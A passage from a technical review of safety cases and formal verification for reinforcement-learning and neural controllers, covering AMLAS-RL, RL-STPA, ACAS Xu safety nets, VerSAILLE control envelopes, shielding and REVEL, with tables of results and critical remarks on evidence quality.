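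### Other ways to divide the argument

In an earlier proposal from York, *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) considered RL systems that keep learning in service. They argue that such a system is acceptably safe if its current configuration is safe, if each change it makes to itself is safe, and if it can otherwise move safely into a safe fallback state. They treat the reward as a balance between risk and benefit, because an overprotective reward could remove the reason for using RL. They also suggest training in simulation so that mistakes hurt nobody, but warn about the gap between simulation and reality. They leave the evidence for their claims to later work. AMLAS-RL requires much more specific evidence, but it covers checking a trained policy before release, which suits regulators such as EASA that want models to stay fixed in service.

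*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024), from Delft University of Technology, lists requirements instead of building a safety argument. The requirements increase with the harm a failure could cause and with the policy's authority, and each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Worst outcome | Match between training and real environment | After retraining |
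|---|---|---|---|
| D | Reduced safety margins | Applicant declares it a fair representation | Applicant declares that nothing has got worse |
| C | A few injuries | Evidence of "a good degree of similarity" | Extensive robustness tests |
| B | Possible deaths | Evidence of similarity, with the main uncertainties tested | New certification, with an exception for added situations that leave existing behaviour unchanged |
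| A | Many deaths | Real environment or high-fidelity simulator, with all uncertainties tested | New certification after any change |

This gives applicants a clearer idea than AMLAS-RL does of how much work to expect, but it sets no threshold for "good" similarity. At Levels A and B, a neural policy may act only in combinations of state and action that the applicant has already tested. The delivery vehicle, with 48 continuous sensor readings, would almost never receive exactly the same input twice, so the rule needs to define how close a combination must be to a tested one. KAN's *Safety in AI systems* takes the opposite approach and recommends that rules focus on the top-level safety claims, because detailed requirements may not belong in a valid argument for a particular system.

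The *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, funded by the US Army, is closer to AMLAS-RL. It has seven steps from requirements to use, including a comparison of several trained candidates (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025). Its main addition is a hazard analysis called *RL-STPA*, described in full in a paper of the same name (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026).

Analysts use the original STPA to look for accidents caused by poor control as well as by broken parts. For each control action, they ask what would happen if the system failed to take it, took it when it shouldn't, mistimed it, or stopped it too soon or too late. A neural policy has no separate "avoid the obstacle" command to examine, so RL-STPA splits the mission into phases, treats obstacle avoidance as one action, and tests it under disturbances such as wind.

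Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery drone that had to stay at least 0.25 metres from trees. In 20 runs past a single tree in still air, the drone always reached the far side. It succeeded in 95% of runs in a wind of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. Three trees close together reduced success in still air to 90%. The team traced most failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength, so they added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close. According to the 2025 slides, training with wind raised the success rate at 9 m/s from 55% to 95%. The 2026 paper gives no results from retraining.

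This kind of analysis could help an AMLAS-RL verification team choose targeted tests. But each obstacle test started at a fixed distance from the tree, so the tests could miss failures that begin when the policy's earlier errors bring it to the tree at an awkward angle or speed.

### Can a well-formed argument hide weak evidence?

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes safety cases for RL components as challenging to construct. It proposes a framework for building them and demonstrates it on three small-drone applications. People who write a safety case set out to support a claim, so they may overrate weak evidence. The RL-STPA drone study, for example, concludes that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s around obstacles like those in training. Yet one of the 20 runs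 at that wind speed failed, and even 20 perfect runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The drone broke its 0.25-metre limit even in still air, though the 2025 slides had recorded that limit as maintained.

Defenders of safety cases reply that writing out the argument exposes its weak points, and the AMLAS-RL example supports them. Imrie and colleagues published each requirement and its test results, so a reader can see that an average result doesn't show that every mission stays within a limit.

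But someone still has to check the argument for errors. As printed, the vehicle's reward formula subtracts a negative cost, which would reward collisions. Another formula swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so it requires at least 60% of missions to end in a crash. These are probably misprints, since the results make sense only if the formulas are corrected. In a real safety case, an assessor would have to find them and check the code. AMLAS-RL's separate verification team provides some of this scrutiny, and it did send the vehicle back. For road vehicles, UL 4600 goes further and calls for independent assessment of the whole safety case.

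### Use by late 2026

No public record shows that a regulator has approved a system on the basis of AMLAS-RL, the Delft requirements or the US qualification process, or that any of them has supported a policy in routine service. Ribeiro and colleagues left trials on real applications and work with regulators as next steps. On hazard analysis, Qi, Dong and colleagues wrote in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) that it was unclear how effective or widely applicable the versions of STPA adapted to machine learning were.

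The original AMLAS has been used more. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa et al., 2026) lists applications of AMLAS and similar methods to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, part of Baidu's open-source driving software, and the RL components of a small research car made by Quanser. Sivakumar (*Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2024) led the Quanser work at York University in Toronto, which is separate from the University of York. That work is the closest to an outside trial on RL, but Imrie and colleagues note that it applied only three of the stages, to an existing policy.

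The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) has mapped its assurance objectives to those of AMLAS and added notes on RL. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticizes AMLAS for concentrating on development and having few software tools to manage the evidence.

York's team has also tried AMLAS on a physical robot arm trained with RL to handle objects inside the sealed gloveboxes of old nuclear facilities. Imrie and Stefanakos (2025), in *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*, describe a laboratory copy of the workspace, a matching simulator and a workshop that regulators attended. They had not yet applied the method more fully. For AMLAS-RL, the team plans to repeat the delivery task with a real wheeled robot trained in simulation, which would test the link between simulator and reality that the team assumed in the first example.

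## Collision avoidance with symbolic safeguards

AMLAS-RL organises the evidence about a policy without changing it. Engineers can also change the system to make strong evidence easier to get. Collision avoidance suits this approach because engineers already have a table that gives the right advisory for each situation, and fairly simple equations for how aircraft move. One design keeps part of the table on board to correct the network. Another uses the equations to work out which advisories are safe, then checks that the network always picks one of them.

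### Storing the table's answers where the network fails

The 45 ACAS Xu networks need far less memory than the 4 GB of tables they replace, but they sometimes give a different advisory. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed carrying the networks together with a "safety net", an extract of the tables for every region where agreement is in doubt. They built it in four steps:

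1. Divide the possible encounters into boxes, using the values at which the table has entries as the edges.
2. List the advisories that the table gives at the corners of each box.
3. Use a network verifier to find every advisory the network could give anywhere inside the box.
4. If all of these are on the table's list, leave the box to the network. Otherwise, store the box with its table entries.

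Suppose the table gives weak left at some corners of a box and strong left at others. The network passes if it can output only those two advisories anywhere in the box. If the verifier can't rule out another advisory, such as "clear of conflict", the box goes into the safety net. In 87% of boxes the table allows only one advisory, so the network must output that advisory throughout the box to pass.

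In flight, a check module tests whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table entry, and if not, it runs the network. Unlike the monitor on the X-62A, this module doesn't need to predict the aircraft's path.

A fast verifier based on over-approximation settled the easier boxes in about 15 minutes. Exact solvers, including Reluplex, took 48 to 63 hours on the rest. The team covered only 304,000 of the roughly 36.8 billion boxes in the full space, those with the two aircraft at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second and no vertical separation. Checking all of them at the same rate would take more than 600 years on one machine. Damour and colleagues argued that these speeds are usually the worst case, because the decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. That argument is a weak basis for skipping the other speeds, since most of the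 failures that Bak and Tran found involved slow drones.

The memory saving is large, although published figures for it differ. A later paper by other researchers puts the networks in the two best designs at about 122 MB and 218 MB, and their safety nets at 162 kB and 39 kB. The network figures look too high, because forty-five networks with about 13,000 weights each, at four bytes per weight, come to 2.4 MB. Pagetti (2023), one of the designers, gave a figure of 3 MB.

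### Using agreement as evidence for certification

Damour and colleagues treat the ACAS Xu table as the requirement because it is part of an aviation standard. Showing that the combined system always gives an advisory the table allows therefore means showing that the system meets its specification.

They set this out in an assurance case (or safety case) with 120 elements, written for the existing guidance on developing aircraft systems. For example, to support the claim that the system is robust, developers must identify and handle the situations in which the network goes wrong. The verifier's results identify them, and the switch to the safety net handles them. The case also includes "defeaters", which are reasons why a conclusion might be wrong. One is that relying on standardised data may not be enough. The team answers this by running simulated encounters with both the new design and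 the original tables and comparing the results.

In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) link each kind of evidence in the argument, such as the formal proofs of agreement and the measurements of network performance, to a learning-assurance objective in the draft of ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE. Some of them sit on the standard's committee, but they call the paper their own free interpretation of a draft that may change.

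The standard has missed its mid-2026 date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. The standard is planned to cover only assurance Levels C and D, which may be too low for a system whose mistakes can cause a mid-air collision. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. That gap does not affect the ACAS Xu networks because they were trained on a table by supervised learning.

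### The 2026 follow-up

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, the open systems that advise turns and climbs. They covered every time-to-collision value and previous advisory in both systems, and varied the network's depth, width and type to find the smallest combination of network and stored entries. Unlike the 2021 team, they published their code.

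Christensen and colleagues could cover much more because they checked individual points instead of boxes. They ran each network on every grid point in the table and stored the points where it gave the wrong advisory, which requires no network verifier. The numbers of points below are calculated from the grid sizes and error rates they report.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
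| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points stored | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for stored points | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per advisory | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

A MiB is about 1.05 MB. The times are for a desktop processor. An avionics computer would be slower, but the system has one second to produce each advisory. Training took 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS.

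The guarantee covers only the checked grid points, while the 2021 boxes also covered the states between them. In flight, the system rounds each state to the nearest grid point. HCAS has grid points every nine degrees, so rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 3,100 feet sideways at a distance of 40,000 feet. The original systems interpolate between table entries instead, so the new system can match the table at every grid point and still give different advice from the original in between.

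### When a safety net stops saving memory

Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table-based ACAS X, which needs 4 GiB. Their HCAS system is about 860 times smaller than that, and their VCAS system about 18 times smaller. But the original HCAS and VCAS tables are themselves much smaller than 4 GiB, and they store a score for every advisory because interpolation requires it. The safety net needs only the best advisory at each point, so a fairer comparison is with a plain list of those advisories.

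Let $n$ be the number of grid points, $\epsilon$ the fraction the network gets wrong, $b$ the bytes needed to store one exception, $c$ the bytes per entry in a plain list, and $W$ the size of the networks. The safety net saves memory only if

$$W + \epsilon n b < nc.$$

A plain list can use one byte per point, because the position in the list identifies the state. For HCAS, the list takes 2.1 MiB, less than half the safety net's 4.76 MiB. For VCAS, it takes about 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the safety net. Each exception in the VCAS design takes about 280 bytes, so the network would have to be right on more than 99.6% of points for the safety net to be as small as the list.

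Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format with 17 bytes per exception would shrink VCAS to about 20 MiB. That is smaller than the one-byte list, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the list to a similar size. The median VCAS network needed far fewer stored points than the average, so a few bad networks probably account for most of the total and might be worth redesigning.

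The real systems are a harder test. The team estimates that covering the full operating range of ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion grid points per network, compared with 53,792 for HCAS. If the error rate stayed at 0.35% and there were still 40 networks, storing the exceptions would take about 2.2 GB, even at a compact 13 bytes each. The flight computer that Christensen and colleagues use for comparison has 512 MB. A richer table would probably also be harder to learn.

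The follow-up also compares the evidence with EASA's objectives. EASA asks for a bound on performance on unseen data. Christensen and colleagues put the generalization gap at exactly zero because no grid points are unseen. Testing every grid point also covers the requirement to test the trained model against its specification. A poor network does not weaken this argument, because it only requires storing more exceptions. But the argument depends on treating the rounded grid as the whole operating domain, and a certifier would still need evidence that the rounding is safe.

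### Faults in the reference

A safety net reproduces any mistakes in its table. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, cite earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues that found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe. A network that matched that proposal perfectly would have been unsafe too. Regulators may accept a standardised table as the reference, but this is a validation decision, and the safety net adds no evidence for it.

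Most policies also have no such table. The AI Clinician produced a table, but nobody knows whether its doses are right. The AMLAS-RL delivery vehicle has 48 range readings, so a grid with just ten values for each would have $10^{48}$ points.

### Proving a set of safe actions

VerSAILLE, a method from Teuber and colleagues, does not need a reference policy. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions a controller may take in each state. The envelope usually allows several actions, so a network can choose among them to improve comfort, save fuel or reduce alerts.

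The vehicle from the X-62A section is a convenient example. It can brake at 5 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and its controller acts every half second. Let $d$ be the gap to a stationary obstacle and $v$ the speed. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows another acceleration $a$ if the vehicle will still have room to stop half a second later:

$$d - (0.5v + 0.125a) > \frac{(v + 0.5a)^2}{10}.$$

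The left side is the new gap and the right side is the new stopping distance. The formula assumes that the vehicle is still moving after the half second. At a steady 20 m/s, it gives the same 50 m threshold as the runtime monitor.

Differential dynamic logic is a language for proving statements about systems like this one, in which a computer makes separate decisions while the physical world changes continuously. The safety claim has the form

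$$\text{start} \rightarrow [(\text{control};\ \text{motion})^*]\ d > 0.$$

"Control" stands for any action the envelope allows. "Motion" stands for the differential equations, which run for at most half a second before the next decision. The star means the two can repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean what follows them holds after every possible run. Since the motion can stop at any moment within the half second, the claim also covers the time between decisions, unlike Bak and Tran's once-a-second checks.

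The proof uses the invariant that the gap exceeds the current stopping distance, $d > v^2/10$, and does not refer to any neural network. People can build such proofs with KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step.

### Why checking single decisions is enough

VerSAILLE next turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the chosen action. Earlier tools used such formulas as runtime monitors. Teuber and colleagues instead give the formula to a network verifier before the system goes into use. The verifier searches for a state in which the invariant holds but the network picks an action outside the envelope. If there is none, the network is safe for any length of time:

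1. The system starts in a state where the invariant holds.
2. In every such state, the network picks an action that the envelope allows.
3. After any allowed action, the invariant still holds when the next decision comes, and there is no collision in the meantime.
4. The same reasoning applies to the next decision, and to every one after it.

The verifier establishes only the second point, which concerns single decisions. The proof about the envelope establishes the third. Reachability tools lose precision as the number of steps grows, but the calculation here does not depend on the number of steps.

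The ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked also covered single decisions, but nobody had shown that they were enough to prevent a collision. In the tail chase, the network's first turn was harmless and only repeating it was dangerous, so an envelope would not need to forbid the first turn. If the encounter began in a state where the invariant held, the network must at some point have chosen an advisory that left no guaranteed escape, and the check would find it.

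Such formulas are difficult for ordinary network verifiers because they contain squares and products, while most verifiers accept only linear conditions, and because they combine many cases with "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues developed a second method, Mosaic, to handle them. It divides the inputs into regions, replaces curved boundaries with straight-line approximations and passes the pieces to an existing verifier. For collision avoidance, this took about 19,000 queries, whereas simply expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

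The approximations can produce false alarms, so Mosaic checks each alarm against the original formula. This exact check is manageable because a ReLU network is linear within each suspect region. One of the collision-avoidance networks passed only because of this check.

### What VerSAILLE found in VCAS

The VCAS test used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe. VCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of these networks, assuming that the intruder aircraft flies level.

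| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with unsafe advice | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 |
| Descend, at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb, at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
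| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

Advice outside an envelope doesn't always cause a collision, because an envelope may forbid some safe actions. But the researchers also worked out examples of near collisions. In one, the system first advises the pilot to climb, the network then switches the advice to a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

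Julian and Kochenderfer had proved VCAS safe against level-flying intruders. The results probably differ partly because the two methods start from different states. Their method follows encounters from the beginning, while the envelope check covers every state from which escape is still possible, including some that an encounter guided by the networks might never reach.

The two "safe" results are narrow. They leave out the "clear of conflict" advisory, so a network could fail to warn the pilot and still pass. When the intruder may climb or descend, both networks have counterexamples too. Once the advisory changes, a different network takes over, so safe results for two of the eight networks do not show that the whole system is safe.

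Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but the method proved it unsafe over large parts of its input space, which ordinary testing had not shown. In those parts, certain unlikely gusts could make the network fail.

### What the envelope depends on

The guarantee holds for all time only if the aircraft or vehicle always moves as the equations predict. If a wet road weakens the example vehicle's brakes, the vehicle could stay within the envelope and still crash, as it could with the runtime monitor. The network check would not reveal the error because the check uses the same invariant.

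Someone must also find an envelope and prove it safe. Researchers had already done much of this work for collision avoidance and cruise control, but the equations for a robot among people or a patient's response to a drug are much less certain. Network size is also a limit. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

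Retraining the network in the safety-net design means building a new safety net by sweeping the whole grid again. With VerSAILLE, the envelope proof stays valid and only the network check has to run again. That check took about 28 hours in total for the eight VCAS networks on a laptop processor.

Both designs are neurosymbolic in the broad sense. The safety net also fits the narrower definition, because its table makes some of the decisions in flight. In VerSAILLE, the symbols are the envelope and its proof, which engineers use before release, and the network then flies without them. Engineers could also combine the methods. Mosaic lists all the regions where a network violates the envelope, and Teuber and colleagues suggest using that list to retrain the network or build a fallback controller. Such a fallback would work much like a safety net, except that its reference would be a proof about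 collisions instead of a table.

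## REVEL: learning with a network and proving with a program

VerSAILLE checks every decision a network could make, which limited Teuber and colleagues to networks with at most a few hundred ReLUs. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces REVEL, a training method that avoids checking the network. REVEL pairs the network with a short symbolic controller that a verifier can prove safe. The network acts only when the controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. REVEL builds on two earlier lines of work, one that replaces the network with something simpler and one that blocks its unsafe actions.

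### Turning a network into a tree or a program

A decision tree maps a state to an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the speed is above 1 m/s. Each path through the tree covers a simple region of states and ends in one action. A tree with 31 nodes has only 16 such regions, far fewer than the on-off combinations of ReLUs in even a small network.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presented VIPER, which trains a network by RL and then fits a decision tree to it. VIPER uses DAgger with the network as the expert, but samples a state more often when a wrong action would reduce the total reward more. This keeps the trees small. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score on the Atari game Pong, while ordinary DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed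 that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

Bastani and his colleagues proved a different property in each of three games:

- **Atari Pong.** They had no model of the game's dynamics, so they checked only how far the inputs could change before the tree switched to another action. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds to do the same for a neural policy on four of the states, and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.
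- **Toy Pong.** In a simplified version with a wall in place of the opponent, they proved that a 31-node tree never misses the ball, after repairing a fault.
- **Cart-pole.** A cart has to keep a pole balanced upright. They proved that a three-node tree keeps the pole up, but only for ten time steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. For a second tree, copied from a conventional controller, they proved that the pole returns to upright from a small region around that position.

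The proof was worth doing for toy Pong because the verifier found a fault in a tree that had played perfectly in tests. The paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. Adding one node to the tree fixed this, and so did making the paddle slightly longer. The original network handled this case correctly, though nobody knows whether it fails in others.

The trees matched the networks' perfect scores in all three games. In a harder task, making a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4% less than the network. The researchers did not prove any properties of this tree.

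Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for short programs, instead of trees, that imitate a trained network. A person writes a sketch, which fixes the general form of the program and leaves gaps for the search to fill. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed "if" statements that switch between PID controllers, which are standard controllers that respond to the current error, its recent total and how fast it is changing. One program the search found controls acceleration using only two of the car's 29 sensors, those for engine speed and position on the track.

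The programs drove more slowly than the network. A lap took 61.6 seconds instead of 54.3 on the easier track, and 159 seconds instead of 110 on the harder one. But the programs finished on four tracks they had not trained on, while the network crashed on all four.

One proof showed that if engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the acceleration command cannot jump by more than a fixed amount. Another bounded the steering and acceleration commands, but the bounds were wider than the range the simulator accepts, so Verma and colleagues considered them of little use there. The proofs did not cover crashes. Proving that a car stays on the track requires a model of the car and the track as well as the program, so a program that people can read and verify may still have no useful safety proof.

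### How a shield plans ahead

VIPER and the program search simplify the policy after training, so they don't prevent accidents during training. A shield can work from the first training step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a safety rule in temporal logic and a rough model of what the environment can do.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learned policy opens and closes the inlet valve to save energy. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whatever the valve does. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The rule for closing the valve is

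$$\Box\big((\text{open} \wedge \bigcirc\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (\bigcirc\bigcirc\,\text{closed} \wedge \bigcirc\bigcirc\bigcirc\,\text{closed})\big),$$

where each $\bigcirc$ means "one second later".

Software translates the rules and the model into automata, which track the water level, the valve setting and how long the valve has had that setting. It then treats control as a game in which the policy chooses valve settings and an adversarial environment chooses any flow that the model allows, with the aim of breaking a rule. The software works backwards from the failures. It marks a state as lost if, whatever the policy does, the environment can force a failure or reach a state already marked as lost, and it repeats this until it finds no more. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a lost state.

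Suppose the valve is closed and the level is 93 litres. If the policy opens the valve and nobody draws any water, the level could rise to 95, 97 and then 99 litres before the valve may close again. The shield allows this. From 94 litres, the level could reach 96, 98 and then 100, so the shield keeps the valve closed. A monitor that checked only one second ahead would predict a level of 96 litres and wrongly allow the valve to open.

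The lower limit works the same way. Once the valve closes, it must stay closed for three seconds, and the tank could lose 3 litres in that time. The shield therefore prevents the valve from closing when the tank holds less than 4 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield takes less than a second.

A shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it. It blocks an action only if some behaviour allowed by the model could then make a violation unavoidable. The guarantee covers the policy and shield together, as *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also states, so the shield must stay in place after training. If the shield always corrects the policy's mistakes, the policy may never learn to avoid them.

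Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, on robots in small grid worlds, on a simulated car and on an Atari submarine game. The shielded policies performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and usually learned faster. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still hitting them at the end of training.

### How REVEL decides who acts

The tank's valve has two settings, but a car's steering angle can take any value in a range. Anderson and colleagues wanted to guarantee safety with continuous actions like steering. They also wanted the shield to improve during training, because a cautious shield built in advance can stop the network from trying good actions.

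A REVEL policy has three parts: a neural network $f$, a symbolic controller $g$ and an invariant $\varphi$, which here is a set of states. The invariant has to contain every starting state and no unsafe state. If the system is in $\varphi$ and $g$ chooses the action, the next state must also be in $\varphi$. A fourth ingredient, the worst-case model $P^{\#}$, gives the set of all states that could follow a given state and action. The policy is then

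$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^{\#}(s, f(s)) \subseteq \varphi, \\ g(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If every possible result of the network's action lies in $\varphi$, the network acts. Otherwise, the symbolic controller acts, and the proof about $g$ guarantees that the system stays in $\varphi$. Either way, the next state is in $\varphi$, so the same argument applies at the next step.

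REVEL never needs to verify the network because it checks only the action the network has just proposed. Verifying the network would mean considering every input in some region. Anderson and colleagues report that leading verifiers could not verify any network from their experiments within half an hour, so verifying one after every training update would have been impossible.

The run-time check resembles the Simplex monitors used for aircraft, but in REVEL the backup controller and its safe region also change during training. The vehicle in the earlier examples moves at 20 m/s towards an obstacle and travels 10 m between half-second checks. If the first symbolic controller brakes at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 80 m to stop, so the network can keep the vehicle at that speed only while the gap is more than 90 m. If training later produces a verified controller that brakes at 5 m/s², that threshold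 falls to 50 m, and the network can act in situations where the first controller would have taken over.

### Lift, update, project

Training starts with a symbolic controller that people have written and a proof that it is safe. It then repeats three steps.

In the **lift** step, REVEL trains a network to imitate the current symbolic controller. The combined policy starts with this network as $f$ and the symbolic controller as $g$. The imitation doesn't have to be perfect, because safety depends only on $g$ and $\varphi$.

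The update step uses ordinary reinforcement learning to change the network's weights and reduce the expected cost. The symbolic controller and the invariant stay the same, so every version of the policy remains safe while it collects experience.

In the project step, REVEL looks for a new symbolic controller that is provably safe and behaves as much like the improved policy as possible. In the experiments these controllers are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the states into regions and use a linear formula in each. The algorithm can split a region in two to imitate the network more closely.

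During the projection step, before each small change to a formula's numbers, the verifier finds a range of values around the current ones within which every controller is safe. It proves this by abstract interpretation, which carries a set of possible states through the controller and the model, much as interval bounds pass through a network. If a change would leave the proven range, the algorithm moves the numbers back into it. It therefore has to verify only the controllers near its path, rather than all possible ones.

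### What the environment model must guarantee

The worst-case model must include every state that the real environment could produce. It can include others, but each extra state makes the check stricter and may cause unnecessary switches to the symbolic controller.

Anderson and colleagues used the known physics to write a model by hand for each test problem. The verifier needed piecewise linear equations, so they replaced curved functions with upper and lower bounds. For example, when an angle $x$ is between 0 and $\pi/2$ radians, its sine lies between $2x/\pi$ and $x$. A model that allows every value between those lines is imprecise but safe to use in a proof.

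If the real system behaves in a way the model doesn't permit, the proof no longer applies. Suppose a fault raises the inflow to the water tank to 3 litres a second. Opening the valve at 93 litres, which the shield allows, could then overflow the tank. Software could detect the fault by checking whether the level had risen faster than the model permits, but possibly too late to prevent the overflow.

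### What the regret bound says

The invariant guarantees safety, but it doesn't show that training produces a good policy. For that, Anderson and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which here means how much worse the symbolic controllers are on average than the best one of their type. Let $\bar{J}$ be the expected cost of the controllers from $T$ rounds of training, averaged over the rounds, and let $J^*$ be the cost of the best possible controller. Then, for some constant $C$,

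$$\bar{J} \leq J^* + C\left(\sigma\sqrt{1/T + \epsilon} + \beta + L\zeta\right).$$

The first term in the brackets depends on $\sigma$, the noise in the training updates, and $\epsilon$, the error in projecting back to a symbolic controller. More rounds reduce this term, but not to zero unless the projection is exact. The second term, $\beta$, is the bias introduced by learning from a sample of experience. In the last term, $\zeta$ is an upper limit on how often the symbolic controller takes over, and $L$ measures how sharply the slope of the cost can change. Frequent takeovers weaken the bound because the network learns nothing useful from actions it didn't choose.

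The bound covers only the symbolic controllers, not the combined policy that runs at the end, and compares them only with the best symbolic controller, not the best possible policy. It also assumes that the cost is convex in the policy, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. Reinforcement learning problems usually don't satisfy this assumption. These limitations don't affect the safety proof.

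### Ten test problems

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control problems, including a pendulum, obstacle avoidance and a car that follows another car. They compared it with three alternatives. The first was DDPG, a standard RL algorithm, with a penalty added for unsafe behaviour. The second was CPO, which is designed for safer training but only tries to keep the expected amount of unsafe behaviour below a limit. The third was a version of REVEL whose symbolic controller never changed.

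The table gives the average number of safety violations per training run for DDPG and CPO. The last two columns show how long REVEL's network and controller updates took and how much of that time went into finding and proving new symbolic controllers.

| Problem | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL hours | Share spent on symbolic controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 74% |
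| Road | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 91% |
| Road, 2D | 113.4 | 70.8 | 5.7 | 95% |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 3.8 | 93% |
| Noisy road, 2D | 107.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 96% |
| Obstacle 1 | 12.4 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 87% |
| Obstacle 2 | 96 | 118.6 | 7.2 | 83% |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 0.4 | 8% |
| Car following | 4 | 673 | 0.3 | 5% |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 5.6 | 78% |

DDPG and CPO each violated the safety property on eight of the ten problems. The table has no column for REVEL's violations because the proof rules them out within the model. Each property covered a limited time, so these results don't show safety over an unlimited run, though the general method allows for it.

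The safety guarantee reduced performance little on most problems. REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven of the ten, and much better in car racing. It did better than CPO on four problems and slightly worse on two. It also beat the version with a fixed controller on four problems, by a wide margin on noisy road and mountain car, so updating the controller was worthwhile.

In the car-following problem, the policy should stay close to the car ahead, which may brake or accelerate at any time. In the trajectories that Anderson and colleagues plotted, the policies from DDPG and CPO braked too late and crashed. The version with a fixed symbolic controller braked first and kept the largest gap. REVEL closed the gap more quickly, braked later and still avoided a crash.

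### Training a network to make its program safe

REVEL's network can remain unsafe as long as the check catches its mistakes. *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022) instead trains a network so that the program around it becomes safe without a backup controller.

"If" statements make this difficult. In one of their examples, a network reads a number $x$ between −5 and 5 and outputs $y$. If $y$ is at most 1, the program sets $z = x + 10$. Otherwise it sets $z = x - 5$. The program is safe if $z$ is at most 1, so the first branch is always unsafe and the second is always safe. The network should therefore learn to output more than 1. But a small change in $y$ usually doesn't change $z$, so ordinary training gets no signal about which way to adjust the network.

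Differentiable symbolic execution (DSE) tracks sets of values through the program and assigns each branch a probability. If $y$ could be anywhere from −2 to 2, three quarters of that range leads to the unsafe branch, so DSE gives that branch a probability of 0.75. The probability falls gradually as the range of $y$ shifts upward, which provides a gradient for training.

DSE samples paths through the program, so it can miss a rare unsafe path even when its training loss is zero. Yang and Chaudhuri therefore run a separate check after training, which divides the starting states into at least 10,000 boxes and measures what fraction of the resulting paths it can prove safe. On four control problems, including aircraft collision avoidance and two vehicles on a track, the check proved about 80% of the paths safe for programs that DSE had trained on as few as 200 examples. The other 20% might be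 unsafe, so a certifier could not accept such a program without more evidence.

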